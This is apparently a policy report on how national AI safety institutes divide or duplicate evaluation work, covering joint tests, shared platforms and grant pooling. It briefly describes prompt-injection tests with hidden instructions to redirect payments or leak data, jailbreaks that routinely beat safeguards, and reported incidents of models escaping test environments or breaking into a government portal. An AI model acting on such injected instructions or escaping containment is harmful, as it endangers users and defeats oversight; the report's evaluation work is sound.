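A new method may also measure something different, in which case the two results can both be right. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American estimate of eight months for another Chinese model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model only five months behind. The American number is for overall capability and the British one is for short hacking tasks, but a minister who saw only the two numbers might think that one team had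 made a mistake.

Translating a safety test is adaptation, but it usually involves some repetition. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in Swahili, testers can't tell whether the language caused the 20 failures until they run the English originals on the same version of the model. That comparison is useful even if others have already run the English test. A translated test becomes duplication when another institute has already tested that language on that model. Kenya and Tanzania would not both need to run the same Swahili questions, although each might want its own questions about elections or local frauds.

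Building another software platform is harder to justify, because it takes engineers away from testing and the British platform, Inspect, is free. The US centre used Inspect's standard agent to test GLM-5.2 and rebuilt a public hacking benchmark to run on the platform. However, if every institute uses Inspect, a fault in it could distort British, American and Korean results in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. One or two alternatives are enough to guard against this. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran the same data-leak tasks on different platforms, which can expose a fault. A new institute could make similar comparisons using existing platforms.

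### The argument for differentiation

The usual argument for dividing up the work is that experts are scarce, developers have limited time, and nobody tests for some risks.

Experts are scarce, and few small countries could expect to match the UK institute, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with bringing top technical talent into government despite offering lower salaries than the private sector. But designing a test usually takes far more expert time than running it, so the shortage is a strong reason not to design the same test twice and only a weak reason not to run it twice. For example, the UK institute's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute put the computing cost of one run at about $46 for GLM-5.2, so ten runs would cost less than $500. Avoiding repetition also doesn't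 always free experts for other subjects, since a virologist who no longer has to repeat biology tests won't be much help with fraud.

Only some tests take up developers' time, since institutes can test open-weight models without permission. But to compare GLM-5.2 with American models at their most capable, the US centre used non-public versions of Claude and GPT with some safeguards switched off. Every institute that wanted to make the same comparison would have to ask the developers for help.

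Some risks go untested, but an institute that stops repeating another's test won't necessarily take them up, and may not know how to test for them. Also, when only one institute covers an area, a single decision can leave nobody covering it. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the US centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on this. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject.

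### The argument for overlap

Supporters of overlap hope a second institute will catch errors, provide independence from any one government, continue the work if the first institute loses its funding or can no longer speak freely, and learn to judge other people's work.

Testers make errors, and a second team might catch bugs that the first missed, though only if it does more than rerun the same code. In their technical report on a 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how staff ran a trial set of tasks and fixed the problems they found, then found a few more bugs when they ran the full set.

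Independent testing matters because the US centre has reasons to find fault with Chinese models. The British test of GLM-5.2 supported the American result. Both teams found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, even though the British used 70 tasks of their own and the Americans used different benchmarks. The British also tested longer attacks, in which GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. The British results give no sign that the Americans had understated the Chinese model's abilities. But Britain is a close American ally, so agreement from a more neutral country would be more convincing.

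Overlap makes testing more resilient only if the second institute does not depend on the first one's government. The UK institute kept publishing on American models after the US centre stopped, but then the US government interrupted its access too. ITPro reports that a senior US official told Politico the policy for "every new frontier model" was to withhold it until American authorities had reviewed it. An institute in a third country could have taken over testing only for models already on sale.

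An institute can also stop work for non-political reasons. The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation work, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Another institute with its own tests could have covered some of the gap. But repeating a dangerous test gives an agent another chance to escape, so a country shouldn't start with these tests just to provide a backup.

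Officials who have run an evaluation will find it easier to spot a bad one, but they don't need to repeat British work for years to gain that skill. Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Visiting staff could learn the same skills while helping with a test that somebody needs.

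### How much a second test adds

A simple calculation helps to weigh repeating another institute's work against doing different work. Suppose an institute has tested for flaws in area A, and its test finds a flaw with probability 0.6 if there is one. If a second, independent test is equally good, both tests miss the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The second test therefore raises the chance of finding the flaw from 0.6 to 0.84, a gain of 0.24.

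The second institute could have spent the same effort on area B, which nobody has tested, and raised the chance of finding a flaw there by 0.6, compared with 0.24 in area A. If finding a flaw is worth V<sub>A</sub> in area A and V<sub>B</sub> in area B, repetition is better only when 0.24 × V<sub>A</sub> is greater than 0.6 × V<sub>B</sub>, which means that finding a flaw in A must be worth more than 2.5 times as much as finding one in B.

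The required ratio depends on how good the tests are. If every test finds a flaw with probability p, the ratio is 1/(1 − p). It is only 1.25 when p is 0.2, but 10 when p is 0.9, so there is more reason to repeat a poor test than a good one. With p at 0.6, a third independent test of A would add just 0.096 to the chance of finding a flaw, so a flaw in A would have to matter more than 6.25 times as much to justify the test.

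The answer depends even more on independence. If the second test copies the first exactly and shares its blind spots, it gains nothing. Most pairs of tests are somewhere in between:

| Chance that the second test finds a flaw the first missed | Gain from repeating A | How much more a flaw in A must matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (independent) | 0.24 | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 15 times |
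| 0 (same blind spots) | 0 | Repetition never wins |

The calculation assumes that flaws are equally likely in both areas, that the tests cost the same, that nobody else is about to test B, and that somebody acts on whatever the testers find. It also leaves out some benefits of a second test, which can correct a false alarm, train new staff and keep a spare team ready. The first test of an unfamiliar risk is likely to have less than a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw. If the chance for B is only 0.3, the required ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25. But real tests are rarely fully independent, which raises the ratio.

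Even repeating a test exactly can help when a model behaves differently from one run to the next. If a model completes an attack on one attempt in ten, on average, there is about a 35% chance that it will fail all of ten attempts, but only about a 12% chance that it will fail all of twenty. The first institute could get the same benefit, though, by running more attempts itself.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

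In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave the British and American institutes a limited period of access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. They published their findings that November in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. Each institute ran its own tests:

| Area | US centre | UK institute |
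|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions: below human experts in most cases, but sometimes above them with software tools | Results not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | Improving machine-learning models: average score of 57%, against 48% | Private software engineering tasks: 66%, against 64% |
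| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The safeguard tests come closest to a replication. Two teams used partly different attacks and reached the same conclusion, so the failure probably wasn't due to one team's unusual method.

The new model came second in the American hacking test and first in the British one, but the American ranking depended on a single challenge. The new model solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), and the top model solved 14 (35%). By the formula in the technical report, the standard error on each American score is about seven percentage points. The British test was still useful because most of its challenges were private, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers.

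Withholding the British biology results may have been sensible, but it left the public with only the American test to rely on.

The two teams also worked under similar conditions. Both had little time, had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, and spent much less on each task than hiring a human would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI warned that users would probably find ways to improve the model's performance and to get past its safeguards more thoroughly. Both teams could easily have missed the same abilities, so their two sets of tests were less independent than they might seem.

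### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gives results from two tests, but the institutes do not state which of them ran each test. CAISI probably ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark which it had also used in its report on GLM-5.2. UK AISI probably ran The Last Ones, since it built that test.

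ExploitBench tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real attack, partly because its designers built in a route to the target. Even so, the second test changed the advice a government would give small businesses, since an official who saw only the first result might have concluded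 that Kimi K3 was not yet much of a threat.

The two tests complemented each other, but neither replicated the other, which would have been useful. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the US centre's own report and 24% in the joint one. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a later paper by the private security company Irregular, used different tests and also found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Irregular has worked with the UK institute before, so it is not a complete outsider. According to Khanna, another tester found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment, which was about hacking skill, had not mentioned any such escape.

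Institutes that test together would do better to follow the 2024 format, in which readers could see which institute had found what. When two governments publish one combined result, outsiders cannot tell whether the second team checked the first team's work or only agreed to add its name.

### Overlap with agencies at home

An institute can also duplicate the work of agencies in its own country, for example on standards. In 2026 NIST relaunched a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which had grown to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists its six task groups, which include testing and evaluation, and chemical and biological security. The US centre works on both. Another group covers bias, which is not on the centre's list of tasks. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or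 accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell how much of its work is new.

Cyber agencies are the most obvious source of overlap, and Britain handles it fairly well. The UK institute (AISI) measures what models can do in an attack, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending themselves. The two have published joint work on how defenders can use AI, which AISI lists on its blog. The NCSC also helped AISI improve its security after the August incident.

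The American arrangement is more complicated. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies behind the classified cyber tests, has lost a third of its staff and almost all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That is a reason to keep a second team at the US centre, but more teams need more coordination. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

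A second agency at home also provides less protection than a foreign institute. It can catch a technical mistake, but both agencies answer to the same government, which can stop both from publishing.

When an institute and a sector regulator need similar tests, it is often best for one to adapt the other's. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and prepare payments. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and trick the agent into sending money to the wrong account. The US centre already has a private test for this kind of hijacking, which uses simulated emails, calendars and documents. A financial regulator would waste months building the same test from scratch. If the centre shared its version, the regulator could replace the office tasks with ones involving payments and customer records. It could then decide which failures should keep the agent out of a bank,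 which an institute without knowledge of financial rules is poorly placed to do.

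## How institutes share tests, tools and results

Institutes can avoid duplicating each other's work by testing a model together, using the same software, agreeing on methods, exchanging results, or paying into one grant programme. Members of the Network have done the most on joint tests and methods. They ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026.

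| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models, two in each strand |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, in the strand on leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud; 119 hacking challenges |
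| Who ran the tests | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, the US centre, the UK institute and Singapore's institute ran the first exercise as a rehearsal, testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to know whether separate teams would get the same score from the same model, so it mattered less that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

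Singapore and the US centre tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and gave it the same eight worked examples, but Singapore initially got 89.9% and the US centre 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network then called itself, reported that the teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on how much the model could write, which can cut off an answer. The other was parsing, in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text and can miss a correct answer because of its format. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If the teams had been testing different models, they might well have attributed the gap to the models.

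The scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, differed for another reason, which was how each team prompted the model. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so it shows whether a model makes up answers. The US centre's score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and the UK's 73.3. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. None of the scores was wrong, but the US score shows what the model can do with careful prompting, while the others show what it does without much help. Teams that want comparable scores have to agree beforehand which of these to measure.

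The US centre ran the third benchmark alone, in 14 languages, and the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores. Native speakers could have written better examples, and the Network's next exercise relied on native speakers.

### Sharing out the languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise and announced it on 10 February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the marking instructions. The other institutes translated prompts or corrected machine translations, covering more than 6,000 prompts in total. Each institute marked the answers in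 one to three languages.

On average, human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In jailbreak tests in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

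The institutes also tested whether a language model could mark the answers. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The disagreements were most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user who has a lock of a named man's hair asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned possible legal problems and explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated marker accepted this answer, but the human marker did not.

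Differences in local law also caused a problem. The Canadian institute handled Cantonese, and one of its prompts was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Institutes that share a test need someone in each country to check that the questions make sense there.

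Some people outside the Network have used the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the findings on weak jailbreak safeguards and automated judge errors in a brief on multilingual attacks. But Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which scores, so the results would be little help to a government choosing between the two models.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, from July 2025, was about agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

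*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In Singapore's strand, most tasks came from public benchmarks. France contributed tasks from one of these benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained unintended traps, such as a request to post several tweets from a file when one of them included a password.

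The two agents passed an average of about 46% and 23% of the tasks. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The results are imprecise because the testers ran each task only once. For a single language, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

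Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which marked the answers, thinks this was because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions in general, including malicious ones. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their grasp of the language improves.

Automated judges did worse on agents than they had on chatbots. On average, one judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. For each language, someone who spoke it therefore had to read 312 transcripts, 156 from each agent. This work is worth sharing because it is expensive and few institutes could do it in nine languages.

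In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same two models on the same two sets of hacking challenges. All three began by allowing ten attempts at each challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each team then varied one setting at a time to see how much it mattered. Institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

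Most settings made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and running more than five attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty. Making the models' output more random hurt the performance of only one model, which Seah and colleagues identify as Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the summary. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but the UK institute's later tests of newer models have already made that finding outdated.

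The teams also found faults in the tests. On one set of challenges, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file. One challenge included an instruction to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A joint test needs a model that every participant is allowed to use, which so far has mostly meant an open-weight one. It also needs staff who are free at the same time, though they don't have to work for an institute. Australia, which had no institute in July 2025, drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and three other organisations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

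The Network does not seem to have held a fourth exercise of this kind. Singapore and South Korea continued on their own with a study of data leaks, which Baek and colleagues published in June 2026. The idea came from the third exercise, in which agents had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes scored safety separately from competence, which avoided the main problem with the earlier pass rates, and such details are easier to settle between two teams than among nine.

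### Inspect and Moonshot

The Network's members mainly run evaluations on two free software platforms, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both send questions to a model, record its answers and handle errors, and both include many public benchmarks. Using either one saves a new institute months of programming.

In the first exercise, the teams ran tests on both platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how well they worked together. Later the teams divided the tests between the platforms by subject. Singapore ran the language tests and its half of the agent exercise on Moonshot, and published the multilingual test questions there. The cybersecurity teams used Inspect, and the UK institute suggested code to convert each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. For one set of challenges, the cybersecurity teams used a version written by the US centre, which saved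 them some work even though the United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise.

Two teams can use the same software platform and still get different scores if they set different token limits, as could have happened with GSM8K. Software is also harder to adapt to other languages than a list of questions. For the agent exercise, the institutes had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

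### What evaluators should record

The Network's members completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. They wrote it for "third-party evaluators", meaning testers who don't work for the developer. It builds on the US centre's draft guide to benchmark tests. Under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, an evaluator should keep a record of:

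- the model's version, the company that hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts and settings, including how random the output was and how much reasoning the model could do;
- the exact version of the test code;
- the number of attempts at each question, and how the evaluator combined them into a score;
- complete logs of the model's answers, and of the automated judge's marking if there was one;
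- every change made while preparing the test, and what difference it made.

The hosting company matters because it may run a compressed version of the model or limit how much text the model can take in. With a full record, a second institute could have found the cause of Singapore's low maths score without weekly meetings.

Evaluators comparing models should always score the answers the same way, but they can use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. However, someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score improves may end up with one that works only on those questions. The guide therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate groups. As a rule of thumb, evaluators use two to five questions to explore, 70–80% to improve the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

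The guide covers only automated tests that others have designed. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person, which make up most of the UK institute's best-known work. The members say that many of its practices also apply to agents, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give agents particular attention next. They have not settled which records a small team should give up first when it can't keep them all.

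### What institutes can share, and with whom

Complete logs are easy to exchange when the questions are about school maths, but not when they are about pathogens.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that when sharing information would be useful, an institute should ask whether the information contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is clearly yes, it should keep the information or give it only to a trusted ally. It should decide unclear cases one by one.

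Under this method, institutes can freely share software such as Inspect, standards for evaluations, and advice on setting up an institute. They need to think more carefully before sharing detailed test methods and the results of tests on released models. Access to unreleased models, pre-release test results, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies should not go to the whole Network.

An institute should withhold some results until a model is released, after which it might share them. A country that depends on other institutes' results will therefore usually get them too late to prepare for a dangerous model. Even close allies cannot count on getting them sooner, as Britain found in September 2026.

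In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can, including the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. It adds that the public should get enough to understand the findings, governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a flaw to fix it.

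It gives three reasons to withhold material. First, some test questions contain dangerous information. The evaluator can instead describe how experts wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples. Second, full accounts of jailbreaks are risky for the same reason. Third, a developer may train its next model on published test questions, even harmless ones. To prevent this, evaluators have to withhold a large share of the questions, which limits how much testing others can repeat exactly.

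The two proposals differ over how far to trust the Network. The Canadian institute counts the Network's members among the bodies that could receive details of jailbreaks. Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing detailed methods, since they could help an attacker if they leaked. Caution seems right while an attack still works, because the details could leak from any of the ten members, and their security varies. There is less reason to withhold them once the developer has fixed the flaw.

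Institutes have less choice about sharing commercial secrets and classified material. An institute that passes on a company's secrets may lose access to that company's models, and the US centre presumably could not share the security agencies' classified cyber tests.

Another proposal, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concerns how closely to work together. In Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, the UK institute and the EU AI Office are the example, and there are four levels of cooperation:

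| Level | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration: both teams work on one problem together | The work is not sensitive, and is urgent or too much for one team | Testing a released model together |
| Coordination: each adapts its work to the other's | The work is not sensitive, and the teams have different strengths | Agreeing who evaluates which systems |
| Communication: each informs the other but need not change its plans | Both would benefit from the same evidence | Passing on reports of AI incidents |
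| Separation: each works alone | The work is secret, cooperation costs too much, or priorities differ | Testing an unreleased model for threats to national security |

Coordination would prevent the most duplication. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the UK institute lead on inventing new tests while the AI Office concentrates on standardising tests and fitting them into regulation. This works only if both sides benefit. If one partner's tools are useful only in its own jurisdiction, the other has given up part of its own work and received nothing it can use. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because companies share confidential information with the UK institute and the AI Office has the power to penalise those companies.

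Most tasks appear at several levels in the proposal, so officials would have to divide each task into parts. For example, two institutes could jointly research how to measure a risk, and their governments could then decide separately how much of it to accept.

Pairs of countries have also signed agreements. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, the two countries planned to share computing power, including some of the UK institute's priority access to a national research computer. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a memorandum with Canada on exchanging information about risks, methods, tools and evaluations. Such agreements record what governments intend to share, but are weaker evidence of what they actually share.

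### Paying into the Alignment Project

A government can also join a programme that another institute already runs. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The Alignment Project gives researchers up to £1 million each and reports that its first round covers over 60 projects, so the average grant was roughly £450,000.

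The Canadian institute was among the original backers, and Australia's institute joined in February. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, Canada signed a $1 million partnership with the UK institute in July 2025 to fund alignment research. That is roughly half a million pounds, or about 2% of the fund. Spent separately, the money would have paid for about one average project and the competition to choose it. By joining, Canada helped to support more than 60 projects and left the administration to Britain.

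Pooling money suits research on controlling AI because a good method should work in any country. It would suit a test of AI in Canadian French less well, since few other governments would want to pay for one. Joining a fund also does little to train a country's own testers, and it won't give ministers quick answers.

Companies are large contributors too. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and roughly ten times Canada's. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. The research may still be excellent, but a government considering joining should ask how much say these companies have over which projects get funded.

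### Has the Network divided the work?

So far the Network has mainly aligned testing methods. In all three exercises, the institutes said that they cared more about how to test than about the results. They have not published any agreement on which institute should test which models or risks. The British and American tests of GLM-5.2 overlapped, which suggests that the work was not divided between them.

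Members have divided the work within individual projects, but these arrangements ended when the projects did. Institutes took on the languages their staff could read, and Singapore and the UK each led work on the subject it knew best. In the short papers that accompanied the 2026 guide, Singapore wrote about testing AI systems, Canada about disclosure, France about priorities for small teams, and the EU AI Office about the risks that a test addresses.

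American participation suggests why cooperation on methods has been easier. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in either later one. It still hosted the Network's San Diego meeting on methods and helped to shape its guide. NIST says the US centre takes part to encourage practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government can pursue those aims by writing guidelines, without giving anyone access to a model or relying on a foreign test.

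To divide the work properly, each institute would have to leave some risks to others and trust their results. The restrictions on the British and American bodies in 2026 gave governments good reasons not to rely on each other this way. A new member can expect to get software, methods and partners from the Network, but it will have to choose its own subject.

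## How a new institute can choose a neglected area

A new institute has to find a subject where its work would add something, and the obvious place to look is a neglected area. Neglectedness is about how few capable people already work on a risk or method, and it is easy to confuse with three other things:

- Importance is how much harm the risk could do.
- Tractability is how much of that harm further work could prevent.
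- Comparative advantage depends on the institute as well as the risk. An institute has it in the work it gives up least to do.

A rough calculation shows why neglectedness matters. Suppose 100 people test AI models for hacking, and five test whether chatbots give farmers safe advice. Suppose also that within each area, every doubling of staff prevents the same amount of additional harm. The value of one more tester is then roughly importance × tractability ÷ the number of people already there. If the two areas are equally important and tractable, a new tester does nearly 20 times as much good in farm advice. But hacking would be the better choice if it were, say, 50 times as important. The calculation also overstates the value of joining a nearly empty area, because a lone tester may achieve nothing where the work needs a laboratory and a team.

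Because of comparative advantage, a new institute can be useful even in an area where another institute is more skilled. Suppose that in one year a large institute could build eight hacking tests or four Swahili tests, while a small institute in Kenya could build one hacking test or two Swahili tests. The large institute is better at both, but it gives up two hacking tests for each Swahili test it builds, while the Kenyan institute gives up only half of one. The Kenyan institute should therefore build the Swahili tests.

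### Empty areas and crowded ones

Safety institutes have good reason to leave some areas alone. Another kind of body may already be responsible. Australia, for example, leaves AI in medical devices to its medical device regulator, so counting only safety institutes would make the subject look neglected when it isn't. The work may also need resources that most institutes can't get, such as classified data on pathogens. Or nobody may know how to measure the harm quickly enough. For example, studying how years of talking to a chatbot affect a child takes years, and the chatbot will have changed by the time the results arrive.

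Areas can also be neglected for bad reasons. The Network's July 2026 guide for evaluators warns that deciding to mark answers automatically pushes people towards testing whatever a machine can score. Subjects that need human judgement, such as whether an answer would offend a Kiswahili speaker, may then go untested just because the work is laborious. A public body can take on some of this work.

A crowded area may still need more people. Hacking is the most popular subject among the institutes, but the label is too coarse for deciding what is neglected, since it covers some tasks that dozens of people do and others that hardly anyone does. For example, in June 2026 an OpenAI model still in training broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the Australian government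 until September, when it wrote to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day. Another test of how well models hack would not have helped much, because OpenAI's containment had failed and Australia did not require companies to report such incidents quickly.

### A procedure for choosing

The French institute, INESIA, published advice in 2026 for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first settle what decision the work will inform, then begin with light tests, and state the limits of their findings. The advice is about single evaluations, but it also works for choosing a subject. The steps below combine it with the Network's guide and add a few points that neither covers. The example is a social security agency that has a chatbot in the country's main language and wants to offer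 it in a minority language.

1. Name the decision. INESIA recommends working out who will use the result and which results would change what they do next. Here, the head of the agency has to decide whether to launch in June, and might agree to wait if the chatbot gives wrong advice about eligibility more than twice as often in the minority language. If the agency will launch whatever the testers find, the institute should work on something else.

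2. Map who already covers the risk. The map should include regulators, universities, developers and private testers, and should record what each has published recently, since a topic on an institute's website may have no work behind it. The Network's guide recommends a survey of public benchmarks, many of which come installed in Inspect and Moonshot. A benchmark that every good model passes is no longer much use for comparing them. Institutes also withhold some of their work, so the new one should ask them directly.

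3. List local assets. These are people, data, laws or partners that others would find hard to get. The agency has staff who answer calls in the minority language and a record of what callers ask. France had a stronger asset in its national testing laboratory. According to LNE (2025), the laboratory had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations before it joined INESIA. A good computer science department is a weaker asset, because many countries have one.

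4. Check access and cost. The government already controls the chatbot, so the testers need no permission from a foreign developer, though they may need the supplier's help to see the logs. Most of the cost will be fluent people to mark the answers.

5. Run a small test. With 60 questions in each language, the testers would probably notice if the failure rate was 5% in one and 20% in the other. They would usually miss a difference between 5% and 8%. A small test is therefore good for finding large problems and poor at ruling out modest ones, and the testers should tell the agency so. They should also read the transcripts, since the Network's members agreed that quality checks are necessary even when resources are limited.

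6. Set a condition for stopping, and write it down before the work begins. The institute might stop if the gap turns out to be small, if another body publishes an equivalent test, or if no official has used the results after a year. Without such a condition, a specialism tends to last as long as the people hired for it.

INESIA's advice favours questions that government officials are already asking. This is sensible for a small team, but it can lead an institute to miss a risk that no official has thought about yet. To address this, an institute could reserve some of its time, perhaps a tenth, for work that no official has requested.

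### Who should build the test

An institute that chooses a neglected area doesn't have to do all the work in it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from a group centred on Oxford, describes four arrangements. An institute can build a test itself, build it with contracted experts, give an outside group a grant to build it, or leave it to an AI company. Building in-house keeps secrets safe and the testers independent, but it is expensive and doesn't help outside testers. Grants allow more experiments and replication but give the institute less control over quality. Companies have the most expertise but also the clearest conflict of interest.

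Officials would choose in two stages. They would first ask who is capable of building the test, and then which of those candidates is the most suitable. Some of the memo's criteria concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is;
- whether the work needs classified information;
- how soon the harm could come, since an urgent test should go to whoever can build it fastest;
- whether the builder has good reason to want the risk prevented.

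The others concern the method. They are how much access to a model the builder needs, what development costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily a government could verify that the finished test works. Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria to three cases:

| Test | What it needs | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Rare skills, deep access to the model, possibly classified data | Institutes and other public bodies, in-house |
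| Whether a model helps people towards such weapons with unclassified information | Rare skills and studies with human participants, but no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly companies under a legal duty |
| Whether someone with ordinary access could misuse a model for hacking | Moderately specialised skills, no special access | The same |

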